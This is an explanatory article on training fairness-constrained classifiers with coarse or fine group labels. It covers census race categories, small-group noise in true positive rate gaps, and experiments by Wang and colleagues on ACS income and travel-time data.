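# Coarse or fine group labels in fairness-constrained classifiers, and overfitting in small groups

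## What does it mean to train on coarse groups and judge on fine ones?

A binary classifier is a program that learns from past examples to answer a yes-or-no question about a new case, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will return to hospital. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a classifier can do well overall and still miss far more of the true "yes" cases in one group of people than in another. A fairness constraint is a condition or penalty in training that pushes some measure of performance towards equality across groups. Whoever applies it must choose the groups, which can be coarse or fine. A coarse label, such as "Asian Pacific Islander", covers several smaller groups, while a fine label, such as "Hmong" or "Japanese", names one of them.

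### Measuring a gap between groups

One example is ACSIncome, a dataset that Ding and colleagues drew from US Census Bureau survey records. Each row describes one adult by age, schooling, occupation, working hours and other attributes, and the label to predict is 1 if that person earns more than $50,000 a year and 0 if not. The dataset serves as a stand-in for decisions such as lending, where a positive prediction brings a benefit and a mistaken negative one does harm.

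Let y_i be person i's true label and p_i the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a high income. A cut-off, often 0.5, turns p_i into a yes or a no. A group's true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of members with a positive true label whom the classifier also marks positive. For Hmong adults, for example, it is the fraction of those earning more than $50,000 whom the classifier predicts to earn that much. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, did not use a cut-off, because fairness measures can change considerably depending on where it is set. They defined a group's TPR as the average p_i among members with y_i = 1, so a high earner with p_i = 0.8 adds 0.8 to the count instead of 1.

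With more than two groups, researchers usually summarize the rates in one number. The max TPR difference is the largest gap in TPR between any two groups, or max |TPR(g) − TPR(h)| over all pairs g and h. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, counting both true positives and true negatives as correct. The table below illustrates both measures with invented figures.

| Group | People | High earners | High earners marked positive | TPR | Accuracy |
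|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,880 | 0.720 | 0.798 |
| Asian Pacific Islander (all) | 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,885 | 0.725 | 0.780 |
| – Asian Indian | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| – Japanese | 1,500 | 700 | 490 | 0.700 | 0.780 |
| – Hmong | 500 | 100 | 45 | 0.450 | 0.842 |

This classifier's TPRs on the two coarse groups are nearly equal, at 0.720 and 0.725, but the max TPR difference among the three fine groups is 0.30. A coarse group's TPR is the average of its fine groups' TPRs, weighted by their numbers of high earners. Only 100 of the 2,600 high earners are Hmong, so their low TPR barely changes the average. Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The Hmong have the highest accuracy in the table because most of them in this made-up sample are low earners whom the classifier labels correctly. The Asian Indian group has the lowest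 accuracy, even though it has the highest TPR.

### Three uses of a group label

A group label can enter the work at three points, and nothing forces a developer to use the same label at all of them.

The group label can be an input to the model, alongside features such as age and schooling. The model can then learn to treat the same schooling differently for different groups. If the label is only "Asian Pacific Islander", the model can adjust its predictions for Hmong people only to the extent that their other features distinguish them from the rest of that group.

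It can be the target of the constraint. During training, the procedure works out the TPR of each labelled group and penalises the differences. One simple version minimises

average loss + λ × (largest TPR gap between labelled groups),

where λ is a number the developer picks to say how much accuracy to give up for equality. A developer can train this way without giving the model any group label as an input.

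A group can also be the unit of evaluation. After training, someone runs the classifier on fresh data and computes the TPR for each group.

Training on coarse groups and judging on fine ones means using a coarse label as the input and the constraint target, then evaluating with a fine label. Wang and colleagues ran each algorithm on the same people under three labellings, which treated Asian Pacific Islanders as one group, as two (Asian, and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander), or as more than ten. They always measured the max TPR difference among the more than ten groups. Because they changed the input and the constraint together, a better or worse result under coarse labels could come from either.

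They firmly advise evaluating on the finest groups available, with error bars on the small ones, and also reporting the larger group if the small groups' figures are noisy. They give no such blanket advice for training. A small group makes an evaluation imprecise, which an error bar can show, but in training it can lead to a worse model.

### Why labels come at different granularities

The labels in this example come from the US census categories, whose history is largely a dispute over how finely to divide groups. Wang and colleagues trace the grouping of Asians with Pacific Islanders to the late 1960s, when activists inspired by the Black civil rights movement wanted to unite disparate communities. In 1977 the federal government made "Asian or Pacific Islander" one of its four standard racial categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No.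 15* (2026) lists the others as American Indian or Alaskan Native, Black, and White, with Hispanic origin as a separate question of ethnicity. Agencies were to use the categories for civil rights reporting, among other things.

Twenty years later the government split the Asian and Pacific category, for reasons given in *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that sets federal statistical standards. An interagency committee had recommended keeping Native Hawaiians in the combined category. Hawaii's congressional delegation and legislature objected, as did about 7,000 people who sent preprinted postcards. Native Hawaiians made up about three percent of the combined category, and the agency accepted that the much larger Asian groups "overwhelmed" their data, which made it hard to monitor discrimination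 against them in housing, education or jobs. They would be about 60 percent of the new category, "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander". Wang and colleagues say that both the 1990 and 2000 censuses used the combined category, but the 1997 decision applied the new standards to the 2000 census.

The same decision let agencies collect finer categories as long as these add up to the standard ones. Census data are therefore well suited to comparing coarse and fine labels, because every fine group sits inside one coarse group and researchers can add fine groups together to get the coarse ones. Splitting a coarse group into fine ones would require asking people again. The Office of Management and Budget also wanted to keep the number of standard categories manageable, and it described them as a "social-political construct" with no scientific basis. Nothing in their origin suggests that the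 same prediction rule should work for everyone in a category.

Fine labels cost money and can expose people. A table that counts the Hmong adults of one small town by income may come close to identifying them. When the Office of Management and Budget (2024) revised the standards again, it required agencies to collect more detail than the minimum categories by default, but allowed exemptions where the benefit would not justify the burden on the agency and the public or the added risk to privacy. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the administration is reconsidering that revision and has moved the deadline for agencies to comply to September 2029, and that in May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its planned 2027 changes to the American Community Survey, the large survey behind ACSIncome. In September 2026 the bureau proposed to stop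 asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the questions could still appear in the American Community Survey and that public comment was open until 2 November.

Outside the census, developers mostly use the group labels available to them. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Sixty-six used demographic labels, including sex (49), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Only 14 used a socioeconomic label such as insurance or education, 10 used a clinical label such as disease status, and 4 used a feature of the institution or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. None used disability, although the law protects it in many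 places.

The count shows which attributes researchers chose, but little about how finely they divided each one. On that question, Mahamadou and colleagues cite earlier work by Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, who found 14 different racial schemes in 60 papers from a leading fairness conference. None of the schemes matched the census standards. Researchers often used the scheme that came with the data, or used two groups, such as "White" and "Non-white", because their method could handle only two. Methods with this limit were common in 2022. Wang and colleagues examined 26 well-cited papers proposing fairness algorithms, and 10 of them offered methods that work only with a two-valued attribute.

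The groups at risk can be much narrower than any of these labels. Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, and identified eleven groups that someone thought a tool might fail. One was young Black athletes. A certain pattern on their heart traces can be normal, but in a patient of Northern European descent it would suggest a dangerous thickening of the heart muscle. A label for race or age alone would mix these athletes with many other people. Another group was patients with limited English, a category that none of the 73 studies had used.

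### How precisely can anyone know a small group's rate?

Small group size is itself a reason to use coarse labels. Before the 1997 decision, the government ran a special test for detailed Asian and Pacific groups, among others, because national samples did not measure them reliably. A true positive rate (TPR) is also hard to measure reliably in a small group.

Suppose a classifier would find a fraction p of a group's high earners if it could meet all of them, and a sample contains n of them, drawn independently. Each one is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The measured TPR is the fraction of heads, and its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

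√( p(1 − p) / n ).

At p = 0.7, the standard error is about 0.084 for 30 positive cases and 0.008 for 3,000. The range within two standard errors of 0.7 is roughly 0.53 to 0.87 in the small group and 0.68 to 0.72 in the large one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many positive cases, because it shrinks with the square root of their number.

The n in the formula is the number of positive cases in the group, not the group's size. The 500 Hmong people in the invented table include only 100 high earners, so their TPR of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.05. Chance still can't plausibly explain a gap of 0.30, but it might well explain a gap of 0.05. The TPR estimate is therefore less certain for a poor group than for a rich group of the same size, even though the poor group may be the one a fairness constraint is meant to help.

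Thirty is a realistic figure. Wang and colleagues kept a fine group in their experiments if it had at least 300 people, 30 positive labels and 30 negative ones. They then split the data into training, validation and test sets, so a group near the minimum would have had fewer than 30 positives in any one set. Their averaged version of the TPR varies somewhat less than the formula implies, because numbers between 0 and 1 with a given mean vary most when each is exactly 0 or 1.

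### The intuition for fine labels, and the intuition against

The table shows why fine labels seem the obvious choice for training when the evaluation uses fine groups. The gap between the two coarse groups is only 0.005, so penalizing it has almost no effect on training. With fine labels in the constraint, the penalty acts on a gap of 0.30, which training can reduce by identifying more of the Hmong high earners or, less desirably, by missing more of the Asian Indian ones.

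But training uses measured rates, and the standard error applies to those too. Ten fine groups with 30 positives each will show gaps in the training data even if the classifier treats them all identically. A constraint that closes those gaps may be fitting chance variation in a few dozen people, which will be different in the next sample. Wang and colleagues found that coarse labels sometimes gave a smaller gap between fine groups than fine labels did, and suggested this kind of overfitting as one possible reason.

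Their other suggestion concerns how alike the groups are. They call a group homogeneous when a model does best by treating all its members the same way. If two fine groups are alike in this sense and one is small, a shared label lets the model learn a rule for the small group from both groups' data, while a separate label means learning it from too few examples. Whether a shared label would help the Hmong in the table depends on whether schooling, occupation and hours predict income for them in the same way as for the people who would share their label, which the table does not show.

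## What happened when the same algorithms were trained at three levels of detail?

In a short experiment on Californian census data from 2018, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and five fairness algorithms three times each on the same people, changing only how finely the labels divided Asian Pacific Islanders. They offered overfitting and homogeneity as explanations for the results.

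### The tasks and the labels

The experiment used two prediction tasks that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) published in *Retiring Adult*. ACSIncome, the income task described above, covers people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100 in the year. ACSTravelTime covers employed people over 16, and the label is 1 if the commute takes more than 20 minutes, the national median in 2018. Its features include occupation, means of transport, home area and workplace area.

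Wang and colleagues kept White people, Black people and every fine group within the Asian Pacific Islander category that met a minimum size requirement, which included having at least 30 positive cases. The three labellings differed only in whether they treated the Asian Pacific Islander category as one group, two groups or more than ten, so the coarsest labelling had three racial groups in total.

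They ran five trials of each combination. Their data split would leave a group that only just qualified with about 15 positive cases for training, 6 for validation and 9 for the final test. They aimed to balance accuracy against equality, measured by the max TPR difference, and took that gap into account when tuning each algorithm's settings. They do not say which of the three labellings they used to compute the gap during tuning. If they used the finest one, even the runs with coarse labels benefited indirectly from fine labels. If they used each run's own labels, only the runs with the finest labels were tuned for the gap that the evaluation would measure.

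### The baseline and the five algorithms

The baseline is a neural network that receives the group label as an input but is trained without any constraint to bring the groups' TPRs closer together.

RWT, short for reweighting, makes some people's errors count for more than others', depending on their group and true label. If a model misses too many of one group's positives, giving those people extra weight increases the training loss from each miss. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same.

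LOS adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is based on differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) proposed in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. Under this measure, the ratio of any two groups' probabilities of receiving the same outcome must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 0, every group has the same probability. At ε = 0.22, one group's probability can be up to about 1.25 times another's, which is roughly what the "80% rule" in US discrimination guidelines allows. The definition does not depend on the size of the groups.

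The other three algorithms have a common structure. They attach a price λ_g to unfairness towards each group g and look for the classifier that minimises

error + Σ_g λ_g × (unfairness towards group g).

In each round, the procedure finds the best classifier under the current penalties for unfairness, measures the unfairness that remains, and raises the penalty for groups whose unfairness is still above the allowed level. The final classifier is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

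Agarwal and colleagues introduced the RDC (short for reductions) method in 2018. It turns each round into an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others, so a developer can use it with almost any kind of model.

GRP is the GroupFair algorithm from *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020). Wang and colleagues used the faster of its two versions. It estimates everyone's probability of a positive label once, by logistic regression, and then adjusts only the cut-offs that turn these probabilities into decisions for each group. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the faster version was almost a hundred times faster than the one that retrains in every round, but it seemed to break the fairness limit more often on test data.

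*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) introduced GRY, short for gerrymandering. It describes training as a game between a Learner, which picks classifiers, and an Auditor, which picks groups. In each round, the Auditor finds the group that the Learner's classifiers so far have treated most unfairly, and the Learner finds the classifier with the lowest total of error plus a penalty for unfairness to the groups the Auditor has picked. Both steps use linear regression, which is fast but can only add up the separate effects of the features.

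### How GRY and GRP discount small groups

Both GRY and GRP weight a group's unfairness by the group's size. In GRY the weighting is part of the fairness definition. Kearns and colleagues state the definition for false positive rates and note that the version for missed positives is symmetric. Written for the TPR, it requires for every group g that

(share of all people who are in g and have a positive label) × |TPR(g) − overall TPR| ≤ γ,

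where γ is a limit that the developer sets. The next table applies the formula to the invented figures from the previous section, in which 15,000 people have an overall TPR of 0.722.

| Group | High earners in the group, as a share of all people | Distance from the overall TPR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.267 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Asian Indian | 0.120 | 0.028 | 0.0034 |
| Japanese | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.0010 |
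| Hmong | 0.007 | 0.272 | 0.0018 |

With γ at 0.002, the Asian Indian group breaches the limit with a TPR about three points above the overall rate, while the Hmong group does not, even though its TPR is 27 points below. This is because the limit applies to a group's gap multiplied by its share. No gap is larger than 1, so a group whose share is smaller than γ can never breach the limit.

Kearns and colleagues had a statistical reason for the weighting. Nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate well, and no imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable group, since it is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They call demanding such fairness "overfitting" a fairness constraint. Yang and colleagues present the weighting as an option, and used it in their experiment on groups defined by every combination of several attributes. They acknowledge that it improves statistical behaviour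 in small groups but gives up some fairness.

The weighting makes it harder to compare coarse and fine labels. Under RWT or LOS, finer labels can put more pressure on the model to treat a small group well. Under GRY, splitting a large group into small ones also reduces the weight on each small group's gap, so the constraint may barely protect the smallest groups when the labels are finest.

### No labelling won consistently

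Wang and colleagues charted the max TPR difference for 36 combinations of six models, three labellings and two tasks. On both tasks, the finest labels gave the smallest gap for some models, and a coarser labelling did so for others. The smallest gap on ACSTravelTime was 0.03 ± 0.01, from GRY trained with two groups. The best-served of the ten or more fine groups therefore had a TPR only about three percentage points higher than the worst-served, although the constraint did not distinguish Hmong people from Japanese people.

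That result is good evidence against the rule that training labels should always match evaluation labels. It is weaker evidence that training with two groups produces a better classifier, because a small gap can also come from a model that barely distinguishes between people. Suppose a useless model gives every commuter a score of 0.44. Each group's TPR, calculated as an average score, is then 0.44, so the max TPR difference is zero.

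Something like this could happen on ACSTravelTime. On national data, Ding and colleagues found that always guessing the more common answer was right 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for logistic regression and 65.0 percent for a more flexible model built from many decision trees. On ACSIncome, by contrast, logistic regression was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for the constant guess. GRY uses linear regression, which is about as limited as logistic regression, so its scores on the travel task may have been nearly the same for everyone. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these runs that would settle this. GRY's lead over the baseline is also hard to interpret because the two differ in the type of model as well as in the fairness constraint.

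The evidence also comes from one state and one year. Ding and colleagues applied three fairness methods to ACSIncome in each state and found that the effects on accuracy and group gaps varied greatly between states. The labelling that works best in California might not work best in Hawaii or Minnesota, where the Asian and Pacific Islander populations have a different make-up. Some of the differences between labellings could also be due to chance, since each test group has perhaps nine positive cases.

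### Two changes at once

The evaluation measured gaps only among the fine groups inside the Asian Pacific Islander category. With the coarsest labels, the constraint compares Asian Pacific Islanders as a whole with White and Black people, so it can shrink the measured gaps only as a side effect. With the finest labels, the constraint covers the fine groups but also White and Black people, so some of an algorithm's optimization may go toward gaps that the evaluation ignores.

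Each labelling changed both the constraint and the model's input. A model that did worse with fine labels might have overfitted through the input, for instance by learning a separate adjustment for Cambodian people from as few as 15 positive cases, even if the constraint did no harm. A helpful input could also have masked the damage from a bad constraint.

Separating the two effects would require runs that give the model fine labels and the constraint coarse ones, and runs that do the reverse. The baseline offers a partial check because it has no constraint, so any consistent change in its gap between labellings must come from the input. Wang and colleagues plotted the baseline under all three labellings but did not use it to separate the effects.

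A model trained with coarse labels may also be able to distinguish some of the finer groups through other features. The standard features of ACSIncome include place of birth, so a model can treat people born in Laos and Japan differently even if both are labeled "Asian Pacific Islander". This clue is missing for people born in the United States, and ACSTravelTime does not include place of birth, though a person's home area might provide a weaker clue.

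Wang and colleagues suggest overfitting and homogeneity as possible reasons for the results, but the experiment tests neither. Evidence of overfitting would be a gap that is small on the training data but larger on new data, with a greater increase when the labels are fine. The chart shows only one gap for each combination, so readers can't compare training data with new data. Evidence of homogeneity would be a rule learned from one fine group that works equally well on another. The same paper reports experiments of that kind on Black and White women and men, but not on the Asian and Pacific Islander groups.

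Overfitting through the constraint is a weak explanation for the GRY result in particular. With the finest labels, GRY would have given very little weight to gaps in the smallest groups, so the constraint would have done little to make the model fit chance variation in them. It seems at least as likely that the fine labels weakened the constraint, or that the linear model overfitted its separate adjustments for small groups.

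### Where to put people who ticked "Other"

A companion study addressed a similar question about people whose recorded race is "Other". In the United States, this category has a more definite membership than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that 97 percent of the people who ticked "Other" for race in the 2000 census also described themselves as Hispanic. That would be a reason to treat them as a group of their own.

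The study compared three ways that social scientists handle the racial category "Other". Separate keeps "Other" as its own group. Redistribute gives each person in it the racial label of the most similar person in the rest of the data, using the straight-line distance between their features. Ignore leaves the group out of training. The study measured results by the AUC for the "Other" group, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

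On ACSEmployment, where the task is to predict whether someone has a job, Separate worked best for most algorithms. On ACSIncome, no approach was consistently best, and Redistribute beat Separate for both RWT and RDC. GRP and GRY could not run under Ignore because they cannot make predictions for a group that was absent from training.

This study measures how well a model ranks the members of one group, so it doesn't directly measure gaps between groups. It shows that the best grouping can depend on the task and the algorithm, even when the category and its history stay the same. Redistribute is also a fairly crude way to find a suitable group. It matches people on features such as age and schooling, but two people can share all of these features even if the features predict income differently in their groups. Wang and colleagues call their version simplistic and caution that the results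 may not carry over to other ways of redistributing people.

### Advice on choosing labels

Based on the two studies, Wang and colleagues recommended choosing training labels by experiment, guided by knowledge of the setting. In an October 2022 summary, Wang explained that both are needed because someone who knows the field can say which identities matter for a decision, but may not know whether two groups have such similar data that the model would do better to treat them as one. The paper's example is the small group described earlier, which resembles a larger one.

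They make an exception for post-processing, where finer labels are more likely to help. These methods usually learn only one or two numbers for each group, such as a cut-off or a probability of flipping the model's answer, so they have less room to overfit. The version of GRP in the experiment works similarly, since it adjusts cut-offs on probabilities it has already estimated. It should therefore gain more from fine labels than RWT or LOS, but Wang and colleagues do not examine whether it did.

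The advice to experiment is hard to follow when groups are small. A developer who tries three labellings and keeps the one with the smallest gap on validation data is relying on about six positive cases in a group near the minimum size, so the choice of labels can overfit just as the model can. Choosing among labellings requires more data from small groups than this study's minimum guarantees, and people often consider coarse labels because they lack that data.

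They also urge extreme caution about letting an algorithm redraw the groups. They discuss a proposal to use clustering to discover "race-like" categories, which other researchers have criticised. An automatic procedure might, for instance, move someone who identifies as non-binary into a gendered group. A merger that improves a model's statistics can still misrepresent the people it combines, so they want human judgement involved in any regrouping. Their advice to evaluate finely does not depend on these concerns about regrouping. They add that if the dataset lacks groups that an expert considers important, developers should consider collecting more labels, with privacy in mind.

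### Later experiments

No direct repeat of the three-level census experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026, although the data are public and cover every state. A year after the original experiment, *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) still listed the right level of granularity as an open question. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that research on finer groups has mostly focused on detecting unfairness and has paid little attention to how the choice of groups affects attempts to reduce it. Its own experiments use images and text, not census data.

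*Inside the Black Box* (2023) applied fairness methods to models that predict whether college students will succeed, using both fine and coarse group labels. At the fine level, it compared each racial group with everyone else, and at the coarse level, it compared White and Asian students with a single group of Black, Hispanic and multiracial students. It recommends checking each group separately after using such methods, because the groups inside the "unprivileged" category can differ significantly from one another. This supports the advice to evaluate with fine labels, whichever labels a developer trains on.

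In a closer parallel from dermatology, *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) trained image classifiers on patients grouped by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the lightest skin, to type 6, the darkest. It trained separate models for types 1–2 and types 3–4, then trained a single model on both groups combined and tested it on each group. The combined model did worse than the separate ones on all three measures, although the drop for types 3–4 was slight and not statistically significant.

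This result seems to favour fine labels, but in a setting where merging gave neither group any additional data. The researchers kept the merged training set the same size as each of the separate ones, so every image from types 3–4 replaced one from types 1–2. In the census experiment, a small group that shared a label kept all its own examples and gained those of its neighbours. The skin-tone result suggests that the two groups are not interchangeable, and that a model for one performs worse when half its examples come from the other. It does not test whether a group with only 15 positive cases would be better off sharing a label with a group that has thousands.

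## How much of a gap between many small groups is chance?

The census experiment evaluated each model by its max TPR difference among more than ten groups. This difference tends to be well above zero even when a classifier has the same true TPR in every group, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest TPRs in the sample, and sample TPRs vary by chance.

Suppose ten groups each have 30 positive cases in the test data and a true TPR of 0.7, so the true gap between them is zero. The standard error of each measured TPR is about 0.084. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from the same bell curve are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, so the expected largest gap is 3.08 × 0.084, or about 0.26. With only two such groups, the average distance is 1.13 standard errors and the expected gap is about 0.09. The table gives the expected gap for other combinations, again with a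 true TPR of 0.7 everywhere. The bell curve is only a rough approximation in the first row.

| Positive cases in each group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Finer labels create more groups with fewer people in each. If 300 positive cases are split into two groups of 150, the expected chance gap is 0.04, but with ten groups of 30 it is 0.26. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this by dividing 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups. All six disparity measures they tried overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares a model's gaps across 15 age groups with its gaps across 40 languages could therefore conclude that language is the bigger problem when the true disparities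 are the same.

Subtracting a constant can't correct this overstatement, because its size depends on how much the groups truly differ. It is largest when the groups' true TPRs are equal, which is what a fairness constraint tries to achieve. If one group's true TPR is far below the others, that group will come last in almost every sample, and chance adds less to the measured gap.

### The noise in the census experiment

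In the worst case, a group that only just met the minimum size set by Wang and colleagues would have about 9 positive cases in the test set. But nationally, about 37 percent of people in the income data and 44 percent in the travel data have a positive label. At those rates, even a group with the minimum 300 people would have about 33 positives in the income test set or 40 in the travel test set, and California's larger Asian groups would have many more.

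The experiment used a fresh split of the data in each of its five trials. Averaging the trials reduces the scatter but doesn't correct the overstatement, because the gap in every trial is too large on average. The averaged gap can therefore be inflated even when its confidence interval is narrow.

Using average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions reduces the noise. A decision with a 70 percent chance of "yes" has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. If the scores of a group's positive cases have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n. With s = 0.2 and 30 positives, the standard error is 0.037, compared with 0.084 for yes-or-no decisions, and the expected largest gap among ten equal groups falls from 0.26 to 0.11.

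This allows a rough check on GRY's gap of 0.03 on the travel task. With ten equal groups, 40 test positives in each and s = 0.2, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.10. An average gap of 0.03 would require s to be about 0.06, or somewhat more if several of the groups were large. This supports the earlier suspicion that GRY gave similar scores to nearly everyone with a long commute.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) also proves that the gap between two groups' average scores can differ from the gap between their acceptance rates by almost 1. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, a cut-off of 0.5 rejects the whole first group and accepts the whole second, although their averages differ by only 0.02. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.99, the same cut-off accepts everyone, although the averages differ by 0.48. The labelling with the smallest gap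 in average scores may therefore not be the best one for a lender who uses a cut-off.

### Removing the noise from the estimate

Lum and colleagues focused on the variance between groups because they could calculate exactly how much noise adds to it. Let Y_k be the measured rate in group k, σ_k its standard error, K the number of groups and Ȳ the average of their rates. On average, the measured variance,

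(1/(K − 1)) × Σ_k (Y_k − Ȳ)²,

equals the true variance between groups plus the average of the σ_k². The correction subtracts an estimate of that second part, using Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k for each σ_k², where n_k is the number of cases. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. In the example of ten groups with 30 positives, the measured variance averages 0.21/30 = 0.007, and the correction removes essentially all of it.

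Intervals need a further correction. The usual way to get one is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. Each new sample adds its own noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each bootstrap estimate, replacing σ_k² with

2Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k − Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k²,

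where Y_k is now the rate in the new sample. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with identical true performance. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95 percent intervals never included the true variance of zero, and neither did intervals with only the first correction. With both corrections, 99.7 percent of them did.

The choice also mattered for a model trained on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 census. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer who trusts the inflated figure may add a fairness constraint that makes the model less useful to every group. Their formula does not apply to the max TPR difference, but a developer can simulate groups of the actual sizes with one shared TPR and see how often chance produces a gap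 at least as large as the observed one.

Another approach adjusts each group's rate before comparing them. If a classifier finds all nine positives in a group, the measured TPR is 1.0, but the true rate could easily be lower. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, compare several ways to make such estimates more cautious. The simplest adds α imaginary cases to each outcome:

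(cases marked positive + α) / (all cases + 2α).

With α = 1, nine out of nine becomes 10/11, or 0.91. In a group of 900 the same addition makes almost no difference.

They recommend a hierarchical model, which first predicts a group's rate from attributes such as gender, race and nationality, then adjusts that prediction as far as the group's own data justify. Combining those three attributes in Adult produces one group of only five people, whose estimate would come mostly from others who share some of their attributes. To test the model, they measured differential fairness, the ε described earlier, on 1 percent of the data and compared it with the full-data value. On Adult, the average error was 2.1 with raw rates, 0.74 with imaginary cases and 0.34 with the hierarchical model. On COMPAS, a set of court records about reoffending, the error was 0.54 with raw rates and 0.39 with the hierarchical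 model, but only 0.21 with a simpler logistic regression.

Borrowing data in this way can hide a group that really is different. If the Hmong estimate uses data from other Asian groups, a truly low TPR will move towards the Asian average, even though fine evaluation is meant to find such low rates. The measure of explanation stability in *MESD* (2026) has the same trade-off, because it pulls small groups' figures towards the overall mean.

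### Testing one group at a time

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether each group's rate differs from the rate for everyone else. They calculate the interval with the ordinary formula if there are at least 30 people with each outcome both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. For four groups in Adult, the table shows 95 percent intervals for the share of the group that the classifier predicts to have a high income, minus the share among everyone else.

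| Group | People | Ordinary interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The ordinary interval is narrowest for the group of two. When a classifier gives both people the same answer, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the group's rate were known exactly. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling from two identical cases always gives two identical cases.

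Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how small a group can be before the test can no longer detect a disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 30 percent of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections for the disadvantage to be significant. The TPR version of the test counts positive cases instead of people, so a group with ten positives would need a TPR of 0.4 or lower to be significantly below an overall TPR of about 0.7. If the classifier rejects 90 percent of people, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even when the classifier rejects all of them.

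Across 20 random splits of COMPAS, a fixed limit of 0.1 flagged one small group about half the time, while the test gave the same result in every split. That result was only that the data could not rule out equality, which does not show that the group was treated fairly.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If no group differs and the tests are independent, ten tests at the 5 percent level produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms when it counts violations. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and flags that group and all those before it. On average, at most about 5 percent of the flags should be false.

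The paper also proposes a score that counts only the "significant excess" in each gap, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 0.17 counts as 0.04 if its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.30, but as zero if its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.39. This makes false alarms less likely, but a small group can have a large gap that doesn't affect the score. A developer could also improve the score by collecting less data, because wider intervals are more likely to include zero.

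Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a fairness measure should not discourage data collection. One of their proposals, the "pessimist's model", presumes that a classifier is unfair until the data show otherwise. It requires every group to satisfy

measured rate − 1.64 × standard error > c,

where c is a minimum acceptable rate. A measured TPR of 0.7 supports a minimum of 0.45 with 9 positives, 0.56 with 30 and 0.69 with 3,000, so collecting more data usually helps the developer. The "optimist's model" presumes fairness and adds the margin instead of subtracting it. With 9 positives, it would accept the same classifier even if c were 0.94.

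### What the largest gap leaves out

Even when measured perfectly, the maximum TPR difference depends only on the highest and lowest groups. Wang and colleagues compare three groups with TPRs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 to another three with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The maximum difference is 0.7 in both cases, although the middle group does far better in the second. The variances are also similar, at 0.143 and 0.130.

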